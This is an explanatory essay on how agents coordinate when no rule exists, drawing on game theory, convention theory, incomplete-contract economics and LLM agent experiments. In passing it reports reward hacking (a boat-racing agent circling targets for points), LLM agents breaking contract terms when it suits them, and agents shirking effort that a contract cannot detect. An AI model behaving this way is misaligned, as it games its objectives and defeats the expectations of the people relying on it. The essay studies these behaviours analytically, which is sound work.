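# Governance vacuums in multi-agent systems: what autonomous agents do when no one has written the rule they need

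## What a governance vacuum is and why coordination needs a rule

A governance vacuum exists when several agents must coordinate and no existing rule settles how. An agent here is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Some agents are simple controllers. Many newer ones are LLM agents, which run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose goal it pursues. A rule is an explicit instruction from someone with a claim to authority about what agents may, must or must not do.

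One of the simplest coordination problems arises when two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for both. Both robots are working properly on legitimate errands, and neither owner has done anything wrong. If the building has a rule, such as letting loaded robots go first, one robot goes and the other backs up. Without a rule, they still have to get past each other, and whatever they do will determine which goes first this time and perhaps the next time too.

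The corridor problem is easy to fix when one owner runs every robot, because the designer can program the robots directly to coordinate. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on multi-agent systems (systems of several interacting agents), calls this bottom-up control. It stops working when the robots belong to different owners, because no single designer can add the missing line of code to all of them. *AgentCity* (2026) describes an internet moving toward the same situation, where agents from different organisations and jurisdictions find each other, negotiate and trade with no central coordinator.

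### Who uses the phrase

"Governance vacuum" has no settled technical meaning. In policy writing it usually means that the law has not caught up with a technology. Maciej Bukowski, in an undated opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), applies it to geoengineering, most of which international law does not regulate. One state could spray aerosols into the stratosphere and alter its neighbours' rainfall. Bukowski does, however, list a convention that covers ocean fertilisation and guidance from 2010 that discourages large projects without a risk assessment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* describes a similar lag, warning that current frameworks cannot deal with the risks that arise between different actors' AI systems.

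Writers on agents tend to use the term for missing institutions. *AgentCity* warns that "a vacuum forms" where no one has built an architecture for governance. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) finds an "institutional vacuum" in the OpenClaw ecosystem, where individual users and organisations independently deploy agents that share open registries and a social network. Ruan starts from the functions that the sociologist Talcott Parsons thought every viable society must perform, splits them into 64 items, and finds public evidence for at most 19% of them. This is a much wider notion than a missing rule, because it includes functions such as kinship and socialisation, which software agents can lack and still coordinate. Both papers also propose an architecture to fill the vacuum they describe, which is a reason to read their diagnoses with some care.

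The nearest older term is the philosopher James Moor's "policy vacuum". In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) argued that computers are "logically malleable": people can shape them to do anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps. New capabilities give people new choices, and policies for those choices are often missing or seem inadequate. Moor added that most computer operations are invisible to the people who rely on them, so a gap can go unnoticed for a long time. He was describing a lack of guidance for people about how to use computers, but the idea applies almost unchanged to agents that interact with each other.

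One use from outside computing is even closer. *We're so limited with what we actually can do if we follow all the rules*, a study of services for abused women during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports a "rule vacuum" in which shelter staff did not know what to do if, for example, a resident caught the virus. One director wrote a policy without waiting for guidance and later learned that it partly matched what the ministry wanted. The director liked the autonomy but would still have preferred a framework. This is adaptation, which means changing one's own behaviour to meet a gap without any new agreement. In this case it included guessing the rule that the authority would eventually make.

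### What is not a governance vacuum

Breaking an existing rule does not create a governance vacuum. In Moor's example, a burglar steals office equipment, including computers. The law of theft already covers the case, and the computers are incidental. Likewise, if an empty robot barges past a loaded one despite a posted "loaded robots first" rule, that rule needs enforcing, and a second rule would add nothing. Some of what writers call a vacuum is a broken rule. Ruan, for example, counts an attack involving 1,184 malicious skills (add-on packages that give OpenClaw agents new abilities) among the symptoms of a vacuum. Spreading malware was a crime in most countries long before OpenClaw existed. But there may also have been a real gap, because anyone could publish a skill without permission, which leaves open whose job it was to check the packages.

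An unclear rule is a harder case. "Loaded robots first" leaves unclear whether a robot with an empty crate counts as loaded, but someone can interpret the rule by its purpose, which is presumably to save the heavier robot from backing up. If both robots carry full loads, that purpose doesn't settle which goes first, and the robots are in a vacuum even though a rule exists. The boundary is therefore a matter of degree, and a workable test is whether competent readers who agree on the facts could get an answer from the rule. Moor described a further complication, which he called a conceptual vacuum. Copyright and patent law were both candidates for protecting computer programs, and people had to decide whether a program was more like an expression (copyright) or a process (patent) before they could say which law applied.

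An agent may also not know a rule that already exists. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment for agents, places a newcomer in a community that follows a norm without telling it what the norm is. The newcomer has to infer the norm from how the others behave and from public sanctions against violators. It should learn the existing norm rather than invent its own, even though the situation looks to it just like a vacuum.

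Finally, many agents need no common rule. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) borrow the two conditions that create a need for coordination from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. The conditions are interference, where agents hinder each other's goals, and dependence, where one agent needs another to reach its goal. Robots in separate corridors meet neither condition. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out that agents on the open internet do not form a society when they interact through ad hoc channels, with no shared protocol, norms or way to resolve disputes. That seems right, but it does not follow that all of these agents are in a governance vacuum. Two agents that gather information for different users can ignore each other until both try to book the same appointment slot.

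### What the missing rule costs

In the corridor example, the robot that goes first gets a payoff of 10, and the robot that yields gets 6 because it loses time backing up. If both go, they jam, and if both yield, they stand and wait. Both get 0 in either case. Each cell below gives robot A's payoff and then robot B's.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0, 0 | 10, 6 |
| **A yields** | 6, 10 | 0, 0 |

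Suppose that nothing tells the robots apart: they run the same software, have never met and have no rule. The natural prediction is then a symmetric equilibrium, a strategy that both robots use and from which neither gains by departing alone. "Always go" cannot be that strategy, since either robot would do better by yielding, and "always yield" fails for the mirror-image reason. So each robot must randomise. Let *p* be the probability that the other robot goes. Then

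- going earns 10 × (1 − *p*), because it pays only when the other robot yields;
- yielding earns 6 × *p*, because it pays only when the other robot goes.

A robot has reason to mix going and yielding only if both earn the same on average. Setting 10(1 − *p*) = 6*p* gives *p* = 10/16 = 0.625, and either action then earns 3.75. Both robots go in 39% of meetings and both yield in 14%. They get past each other in the remaining 47%.

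Now suppose the building posts a rule that A goes first. A gets 10 and B gets 6, so A gains 6.25 compared with having no rule, and even B, the robot the rule disfavours, gains 2.25. The rule needs no enforcement, because B would drop from 6 to 0 by going and A from 10 to 0 by yielding. Both robots also gain with other numbers. If going first is worth *a*, yielding is worth *b* and failure is worth nothing, each robot's payoff without a rule is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). That equals *b* times a fraction smaller than one, so it is always less than the yielding robot gets under a rule.

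Giving the robots a common goal does not remove the problem. Suppose one designer writes a single program for both, to maximise their joint earnings, but gives them no means of telling each other apart. Each robot then earns 16*p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at *p* = 0.5, where each earns 4, which is still less than 6. The robots lack a difference that both can observe, such as load, arrival time or serial number, and a rule for what that difference means. Early research on multi-agent systems applied this lesson. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin called their 1994 book on automated negotiation *Rules of Encounter* because, as *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) puts it, the designed object is the rules rather than the negotiators.

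B gains from an A-first rule compared with the randomising equilibrium. But if B is twice A's size and smaller robots have always made way for it, B already gets 10, and the new rule reduces its payoff by 4. In that case, the rule overturns a settled practice rather than filling a vacuum.

### Why this does not settle which rule to adopt

"A goes first" and "B goes first" are equally good by every test used so far. Each yields 16 in total, leaves both robots better off than having no rule, and is stable once in place. They differ only in who gets the 10. Turn-taking would give both robots 8 on average, which looks fairer, but it requires a shared memory of whose turn it is, and one robot must still go first the first time. A rule such as "the robot coming from the north goes first" also averages 8 each if both robots come from the north half the time. But if A's depot is at the north end,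 A always goes first under this rule, even though it sounds neutral.

The robots, or their owners, may therefore agree that any rule beats none and still fail to adopt one. Suppose they expect to meet 100 times. If B accepts an A-first rule at once, it earns 600. If B holds out, it earns 3.75 per meeting until A gives in and 10 per meeting afterwards, so holding out pays as long as A gives in before the 64th meeting. The same holds for A. If both hold out to the end, each earns 375, far less than the 600 either could have earned by conceding at the start. Choosing a rule is therefore the same kind of coordination problem as the corridor itself, and the payoffs don't determine the answer to either.

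### Focal points, conventions and norms

Since the payoffs don't settle the choice, agents need another way to make it. The economist Thomas Schelling described one in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had no way to communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers are no better in themselves than the alternatives, but they stand out, and each person can expect the other to notice this. An option on which expectations converge in this way is called a focal point. In the corridor, robots with the serial numbers 1 and 2 might both settle on "1 goes first". For LLM agents, training text is an obvious source of focal points because it is full of human customs. *NormGym* therefore uses unfamiliar norms, so that an agent is less likely to succeed by recalling a custom from its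 training.

A focal point can settle a single meeting. When meetings repeat, a convention can grow. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), told of his home town, Oberlin in Ohio, where the telephone exchange cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back they got the engaged tone, and if both waited nothing happened. The residents came to a practice in which the original caller rang back and the other party waited. This is the corridor with telephones. On Lewis's account, a regularity in behaviour is a convention when

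- everyone in the group conforms to it;
- everyone expects the others to conform;
- everyone prefers to conform provided that the others do, in a situation where some other regularity would have served as well;
- and all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

A convention can start by accident, without anyone issuing it. If B happens to go in fewer than 62.5% of meetings, A does better by always going, and once A always goes, B does better by always yielding. Robots that learn from experience will therefore tend to move away from the randomising equilibrium towards one of the two orderly outcomes, and chance may decide which one. Experiments with the naming game, in which agents must agree on a name for something, show this happening among language models. Once the robots reach one of these outcomes, they stay there, even if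 it is a bad one.

Under the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, which Darius and colleagues use, people follow a social norm because they expect enough others to follow it, and because they expect that others think they should and may punish them if they do not. Conventions lack this second expectation. People follow a moral rule out of conviction, whatever others do. If B yields only because going would earn it nothing, it is following a convention. If other robots later refuse to make way for a robot that jumped its turn, there is a norm against jumping turns.

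Conventions and norms can be hard to tell apart from outside until an agent violates one and others have a chance to respond. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) examines incidents in which agents shared online spaces that no one administered and developed labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP for managing shared resources. The paper accepts that the agents adopted conventions, but leaves open how far they complied with them and whether they responded to violations in a way that would indicate enforced norms.

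In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit sorted norms by the problem they solve, which explains why some need punishment and others hardly do. A coordination norm picks one of several workable arrangements, and nobody gains by breaking it alone. A norm for a prisoner's dilemma has to stop people from defecting even though each of them gains by it whatever the others do. In a shared fishery, for example, each boat does better by taking more, but if they all do, the fish run out. A norm of partiality preserves an arrangement that already favours one side. The corridor rule is mainly a coordination norm, but it is also slightly partial because one robot gets 10 and the other gets 6. *NormGym* counts 16 coordination norms and 11 allocation norms (who gets a contested resource) as separate families among its 50 norms, though "A goes first" would fit in either.

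### Imposed, emergent and hybrid norms

Darius and colleagues distinguish three ways norms can originate in multi-agent systems. In the prescriptive approach, a designer or authority imposes norms from outside, usually as formal obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In the emergent approach, norms arise from repeated interaction, as agents watch one another, imitate what works and respond to reward or punishment. In the hybrid approach, agents start with some norms and can develop others.

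An imposed norm has a known author, so people know whom to ask when it doesn't cover a case and whom to blame when it is bad. But the author has to foresee the situations it must cover. Lee and colleagues add that rules can be too strict, which suppresses the agents' autonomy, or too weak to channel it. A rule that works for a few agents can also fail among many. In their example, a turn-taking protocol breaks down in a large group once some agents learn to pre-empt the rest by flooding the channel.

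Emergent norms suit open systems in which nobody can write the rules in advance. But Darius and colleagues warn that such norms may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, that early accidents can lock them in, and that they may exclude agents that do not conform. Emergent norms can also involve leaders. In the literature that Darius and colleagues review, norms can spread through a "normative advisor", a leader-like agent that gathers feedback, adjusts the group's rule and broadcasts it back, or through role models whom others copy.

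None of this amounts to authorisation, which is permission from those entitled to give it. Suppose the two robots learn to pass each other quickly by swerving into a side passage where people walk. The practice is stable and works well for both robots, and each expects the other to keep to it. But the pedestrians, who are worse off, never agreed to it, and the robots' owners may not know about it. The robots' agreement solved their own problem, but it doesn't establish that they had any right to solve it that way.

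### Ways to fill the gap

Agents and the people responsible for them have several ways of getting past a missing rule:

- Imitation: an agent copies what another did, and the practice spreads with no decision by anyone.
- Voting: the agents propose rules and count votes, as in the simulated fishery of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), where they write their laws as code.
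- Appointing a coordinator: one agent or person gets the right to decide for the rest.
- Stopping to ask: an agent halts until someone with authority answers, and the corridor stays blocked in the meantime.
- A ruling after the fact: the agents act on their own judgement, and an authority decides later which of their actions stand.
- Renegotiation: the parties change their agreement once the gap has appeared, which is the usual remedy for an incomplete contract, one that does not say what happens in every situation that can arise.

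## Why rules are left incomplete and what renegotiation costs

Almost every agreement leaves something to renegotiate. Economists and lawyers have studied why for decades, mostly in contracts between people and firms. They also found that the prospect of renegotiation can do harm, because a party that expects a poor bargain later may refuse to invest now.

### Why nobody writes the complete rule

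Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it has no term for a hurricane that wipes out the crop or for peas that arrive rotten, and the parties presumably wouldn't want it applied literally in either case.

One cause of such gaps is limited foresight. The owners of the corridor robots may never have imagined that a fire door could close behind one of them. Another cause is the cost of drafting rules. The owners could list 500 unusual encounters and agree on an answer to each, but if most never happen, the drafting costs more than it saves.

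Even with better foresight and easier drafting, some rules would stay incomplete because they would depend on facts that outsiders can't check. Suppose both owners can see that A's cargo is fragile, but a building manager who looks into the dispute an hour later can't. A rule that gives fragile cargo priority is hard to enforce in this case, because either owner can deny what happened. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. They use the term "non-contractible" for anything that a contract can't usefully depend on.

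Some gaps are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then, or they may prefer to leave the point to a court. A party may also stay silent to avoid revealing what it knows. If A's owner knows that her robot's brakes are wearing out, she has a reason not to propose a clause on brake failure, because B's owner would ask why she wants one.

More careful drafting can fix an oversight, but it can't make a fact verifiable or get a party to disclose information it would rather hide.

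### Adapting after the fact

The economist Oliver Williamson took incomplete contracts as given and asked how well the parties could adapt once a gap appeared. In a 1991 article he separated autonomous adaptation, in which each party responds alone, from coordinated adaptation, in which they have to change together. A robot that finds another corridor adapts autonomously. Two fleets that want a new signalling system have to adopt it on the same day, because a fleet that switches alone can no longer signal to the other. Williamson thought markets handle autonomous adaptation well and firms are better at the coordinated kind. A firm's manager can order everyone to change, in his account, but robots with different owners have no such manager.

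Williamson also described a "fundamental transformation". Before signing, each owner can choose among many partners. Once an owner has spent money on something useful only in that relationship, leaving becomes expensive, and competition among potential partners no longer protects her.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose A's owner can spend 30 to refit her robots for the loading dock at B's owner's warehouse. The refit would save both fleets time and raise the owners' joint surplus (their combined earnings before subtracting the 30) by 50, for a net gain of 20. But the refit is useless at any other warehouse, and the contract has no term for dividing the gain.

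The owners will have to bargain over the 50 after the refit. By then A's owner has spent her 30 and can't get it back, so the spending gives her no extra leverage. If they split the gain equally, she recovers 25 and ends up 5 worse off than if she had done nothing. She can work this out in advance, so she doesn't refit, and the net gain of 20 is lost. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it can happen without anyone lying or breaking a promise.

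With a share *s* of the gain, A's owner earns 50*s* − 30, so she needs at least 60% to cover the refit. In a 1986 article on the costs and benefits of ownership, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed how ownership can change that share, as did Hart and John Moore in later work. They treated owning an asset as holding the residual control right over it, the right to decide whatever the agreement leaves open. If A's owner controlled the dock, she could decide who uses it in any situation the contract doesn't cover, and B's owner would bargain from a weaker position. Suppose this raises her share to 80%. She then receives 40, keeps 10 after paying for the refit, and goes ahead.

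| | Does A's owner refit? | A's owner's net gain | B's owner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split in renegotiation | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's owner holds the control right | Yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In this comparison, the right costs B's owner nothing, since he gains 10 from a refit that would otherwise not happen. If A's owner would have refitted anyway, perhaps because the work cost only 20, the right costs B's owner 15, because he gets a fifth of the gain instead of half.

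The right can also discourage B's owner from investing. Suppose he could spend 12 on remapping the warehouse, which would raise the joint surplus by another 40. With an equal split he would recover 20, so he would invest. With a fifth he would recover only 8, so he wouldn't, and the owners would lose a net gain of 28 to secure one of 20. A share of 60% to 70% for A's owner would lead both of them to invest, but control over a dock can't be divided that precisely. Grossman and Hart advised giving control to the party whose non-contractible decisions matter more to the joint result, which here is B's owner.

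A residual control right settles who may fill a gap in the rules without specifying how. That makes it useful when nobody can foresee the gap, but risky for others affected by the decision.

### Default rules and standards

Legal default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, can fill many gaps before anyone has to bargain. An obvious default is the term most parties would have chosen, since it saves them the trouble of writing it. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that lawmakers should sometimes pick a term that at least one party would not want, which they called a penalty default, to make that party speak up.

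Their best-known example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle while it waited. The court denied the millers their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that a delay would stop the mill. A miller who wants to be covered for lost profits must therefore explain the risk beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. A default that makes A's owner pay for any brake failure she didn't disclose would likewise remove her reason for keeping quiet.

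Lawmakers also choose between rules and standards. "Loaded robots first" is a rule in this sense. "The robot with the more urgent errand goes first" is a standard, because someone still has to decide what counts as more urgent. Louis Kaplow argued in a 1992 article on the economics of this choice that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge gives a standard much of its content afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply than standards. If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply, and a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply, the rule is cheaper overall after 30 uses.

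Standards can cover events that nobody foresaw, which makes them attractive for agents in unfamiliar situations. But someone has to interpret them. If each robot in the corridor decides that its own errand is more urgent, they jam just as they would with no rule, and a ruling the next morning comes too late to help.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this economics to the design of AI. A reward function is a formula that scores an agent's actions, and the agent learns to act in ways that score well. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game with a reward for points, and the system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such design errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.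 Designers can't think of everything, extra detail takes effort, and no one knows how to express some goals as a reward.

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path. Nothing in the reward function covers vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that a court might make her pay for the damage, that her employer might sack her, and that she would feel ashamed. Courts and culture have in effect added a term to her contract, and because both sides know this when they sign, they can safely keep the contract short.

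Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want agents that can predict what a community would punish and count that against an action when deciding whether to take it. Programming every unwritten term into the robot would be as hopeless as writing the complete contract, and the right answer varies with the circumstances. Breaking a vase is acceptable if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients.

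Paying teachers by test results encourages them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a flat salary can work better. The paper also applies this lesson to designers, who may do better to weaken a reward for something measurable if it draws effort away from something that can't be measured.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a worker has interests of her own before she signs anything, whereas a designer chooses the machine's goal. They answer that the difference shrinks once training has given a system a goal that conflicts with its designer's. They also concede that outside penalties are hard to apply to machines. A software agent has no wages to lose and, if its owner can replace it with a fresh copy, hardly any reputation. A court can fine the owner, but the owner may not have been watching the agent. They suggest building the penalty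 into the agent, as an equivalent of shame.

In a 2020 review of what principal-agent economics can contribute to the study of AI risk, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson noted two further limitations of its models, which usually assume that contracts can be enforced and seldom consider agents far more capable than their principals. Courts will not fill the gaps in a contract if the agent can evade or mislead them.

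The original contrast between the worker and the robot is partly out of date. The robot of 2018 had to learn about vases from scratch, while a language model has been trained on a lot of text about vases and how people react to broken ones. But the worker behaves acceptably both because they know what others expect and because they have a reason to care, and the experiments below suggest that LLM agents can lack such a reason.

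The analogy also leaves out much of what happens in a governance vacuum. A reward function resembles a contract between one owner and one agent. Even if each corridor robot's reward function made it do exactly what its owner wanted, the two robots would still need a rule for who goes first. Courts and culture can help with that only if a similar problem has come up before.

### From formal contracts to LLM agents

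Before LLM agents were common, researchers tested contracts on agents that learn by trial and error. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added a contracting stage to games in which each agent's interest conflicts with the group's. Agents could agree to binding transfers of reward, so that an agent that harmed the others would have to compensate them. The researchers prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is then socially optimal. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is its best reply at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The proof assumes that the agents can observe everything relevant and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, which rules out most causes of incompleteness. Even then, the agents had trouble learning to contract, and the researchers introduced a training method to help them.

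*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that LLM agents often left unusual events out of their contracts, although writing in ordinary language ought to make such events easier to cover. The agents also negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that makes concessions by a fixed procedure, and they broke terms when it suited them. The paper leaves renegotiation to future work.

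*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests renegotiation directly by having Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play buyer and seller in a hold-up game. The seller can spend $8,000 adapting a machine to the buyer's needs, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer can see whether the seller has done so, but no court can verify it.

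One remedy is an option that lets the buyer purchase the machine for $15,000 or not at all. The buyer will then buy only an adapted machine, so the seller spends $8,000 to adapt it and earns $7,000. But suppose the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer. Once the seller has spent the $8,000, it does better to accept an offer of $1,000 than to get nothing, so a seller that foresees this won't adapt the machine.

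The human figures in the table come from a laboratory experiment that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the seller invested.

| Contract | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, with renegotiation allowed | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option, with renegotiation ruled out | 90.9% | 100% |

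About two thirds of the human sellers invested under the renegotiable option, even though it should have been worthless to them too. Hoppe and Schmitz's explanation is that the contract price served as a reference point for what each side felt entitled to. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's framework, culture supplied a term that the contract lacked. Culture supplied no such term for the agents. When Yao and colleagues asked buyer agents on their own to price a machine that the seller had already adapted, none offered more than $1,000.

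To check whether the agents were simply recalling the textbook answer, the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would want even an unadapted machine at the option price, which made adaptation a waste of money. None of the 48 sellers adapted. Sellers also made the same investment choices in a version without an instruction to maximise profit, so that instruction alone does not explain their behaviour. The comparison with people is looser because it is between a new experiment and an old one with different procedures. The prompts also spelled out every payoff and told the agents that the parties would never meet again. Firms that trade for years have reputations to protect, and their agents might behave differently if they took that into account.

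For a one-off deal, the practical lesson is to rule out renegotiation. This protects the investor's share, but it also prevents the parties from repairing the contract when something unforeseen happens. Suppose the seller adapts the machine and the buyer's plans then change, so that the machine is worth only $12,000 to the buyer. The buyer won't pay $15,000 and the contract forbids any other sale, so the machine goes unused, even though both sides would gain from a sale at $6,000. A ban on renegotiation also works only if the parties can bind themselves to it, which is hard when both would like to drop it.

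In a separate part of the study, the buyer made the investment, and either the buyer or a pricing program set the price. Both large models invested when they could set the price and not otherwise, as theory predicts, and chose the most profitable level of investment in all 768 decisions. The right to set the price was worth less to two smaller models, which lost much of what they could have earned with it. GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of $88,900 of an attainable $137,000, mostly because it misjudged the program and offered it far more than necessary.

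### What the formal result proves

Gregory Rehm, who built the simulated fishery where agents write their own laws, found that self-government did not save the group from severe scarcity. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* calls this consistent with a theorem by Huang, Tharas and colleagues in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026). The theorem shows that rules alone can't close the welfare gap when they can't anticipate every contingency.

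The theorem concerns a designer who can't tell some states of the world apart and must apply one rule to each group of states that look alike. Suppose that robot A carries urgent medicine in one meeting out of ten, and robot B does in another one out of ten. Going first is worth 30 to a robot carrying urgent medicine, instead of the usual 10. The building can't detect which cargo is urgent. If it posts "A goes first", the robots earn a total of 16 when B has the medicine, instead of the 36 they would earn if B went first. They lose 20 in a tenth of their meetings, or an average of 2 per meeting. Posting "B goes first" does no better.

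Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap of a rule *M* as

Δ(*M*) = the average, over all states, of (the highest possible total − the total in the best equilibrium among self-interested agents under *M*).

The next assumption, strict incontractibility, is that for every rule the designer could choose, there are states with a positive probability in which no best joint action is an equilibrium. In those states self-interested agents fall short of the highest total, and in no state can they exceed it, so the loss Δ(*M*) is positive for every rule. Because the model has finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest amount *d* by which a total can fall short of the best, and a smallest probability *q* of any state, so every rule loses at least *q* × *d*.

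The proof is sound but short, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The theorem's importance depends on how often that assumption holds, and a rule can sometimes get around missing information. For example, the building could post the rule "A goes first unless B pays A 10". B earns 6 by waiting. Paying earns it 20 if it is carrying medicine and nothing otherwise, so it pays only when it has medicine. The robots then always pass in the best order, even though the building can't see the cargo. The theorem doesn't apply here because the best action has become an equilibrium.

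Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued more generally in 1999 that parties can in principle design a contract that does as well as a complete one, as long as they can foresee how much might be at stake, even if they can't describe the events that would put it at stake. Hart and Moore replied the same year that such schemes can fail if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate. The building's fee has the same limits, since someone must be able to collect it and someone must have realised that going first might occasionally be worth much more to B.

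Rehm's summary is therefore too strong. Unforeseen contingencies sometimes, but not always, create a welfare gap that rules can't close. Huang and colleagues accept that their property fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when it can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. Yet they claim in their preprint's abstract that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, and in the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that no "common" mechanism can. Neither adjective is part of the theorem. The theorem also probably doesn't explain Rehm's fishery, where agents drafted laws that might have saved the group and then voted them down.

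Huang and colleagues propose to close the gap with prosocial agents, which give weight to the welfare of others. They tested the idea with five language models in games where a contract could require cooperation but couldn't detect how much effort an agent put in. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents told to be selfish scored 38.9 out of 100 for efficiency when a program enforced the contract, because they cooperated as required but put in less effort. Agents told to maximise the group's total scored 99.9.

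That contrast partly reflects the instructions, since the researchers told one group to pursue what they were measuring. Their baseline agents, which had neither instruction, scored 9.2 without a contract, 87.3 with an enforced one and 88.7 with an unenforced one. Even an incomplete contract closed most of the gap for them. The paper also acknowledges that a single selfish agent can exploit prosocial agents and bring down the group. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for methods of sustaining cooperation, adds that simple ways of making language models prosocial may not work under real incentives.

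Huang and colleagues also let agents write and revise contracts in their own simulated fishery. Agents often set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain, and kept these emergency limits when it could have supported larger catches. When an enforced contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. Yao's buyers, by contrast, took every chance to escape the contract price. The difference probably arose because a buyer could reopen the price alone and keep nearly all the gain, whereas a fishing agent had to persuade a majority to change a rule that already worked to some extent.

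## How agents in the naming game settle on a convention

Agents can form a majority most easily when none of them cares which rule wins. Researchers study that case with the naming game, in which agents score by choosing the same name as a partner and every name is worth the same. The researchers deliberately leave out a rule for which name to use. The owners of the corridor robots play a naming game if they must agree on either "northbound first" or "southbound first" and don't mind which. The robots themselves don't play one when they meet, because they need to make opposite moves.

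### One round of the game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with LLM agents, and *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. Their standard group has 24 agents, all copies of one model, and ten names, each a single letter. An interaction goes like this:

1. A program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets a prompt with the payoffs, the ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, and a record of its own last five interactions: what it chose, what its partner chose and how it scored.
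3. Both choose a letter at the same time, without talking.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. Otherwise each loses 50.
5. The program updates both memories, drops anything older than five interactions and draws another pair.

The prompt describes 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2". It doesn't mention a population, so an agent has no way of knowing that its partner keeps changing, and the group gets no reward for agreeing as a whole. The resulting convention therefore lacks the shared knowledge in Lewis's Oberlin example, where everyone knew that everyone else followed the practice.

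In the classic simulation, which predates language models, a speaker picks a word from its list. If the listener also has the word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives the benchmark for this version. The number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of agents, so a group four times as large needs eight times as many. Language models don't follow the classic rule exactly, because as listeners they sometimes keep their other words after hearing one they already have, or replace their whole list with a word that is new to them.

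### How a chance lead grows

Suppose there are only two names, Q and M, and each of 24 agents tosses a coin for its first choice. An exact 12–12 split is unlikely (16%), and one name leads by 14 to 10 or more in 54% of cases. Say that M leads 14 to 10, so that a share *x* = 58% of the agents use it. Each agent then meets five partners and adopts whichever name most of them used. The chance that an agent adopts M is

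10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵,

which is the chance that at least three of the five partners said M. For *x* = 58% it comes to 65%. If 65% of the agents now say M, the next step gives 77%, and the two after that give 92% and 99%. No agent has counted the group at any point.

M's lead can grow only when agents weigh several encounters together, rather than remembering only the last one. In Ashery's data, agents running Llama 3.1 kept a name that had just matched 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. But if two mismatched agents both switch, they swap names, and M's lead stays the same.

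For three of the four models, groups choosing among ten letters had settled on one by about population round 15. A population round is a batch of pairings in which each agent plays once or twice on average. Llama 2, the fourth and oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups that could use the whole alphabet. Without a rule, the agents therefore lost points for a short time, and they shared the losses.

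### Why the same name keeps winning

If the winning name were random, Q and M would each win about half the time. On their first move, with nothing in memory, agents of all four models chose M between 48.7% and 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. Yet the groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude result is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. Ashery and colleagues call this group preference for one name a collective bias.

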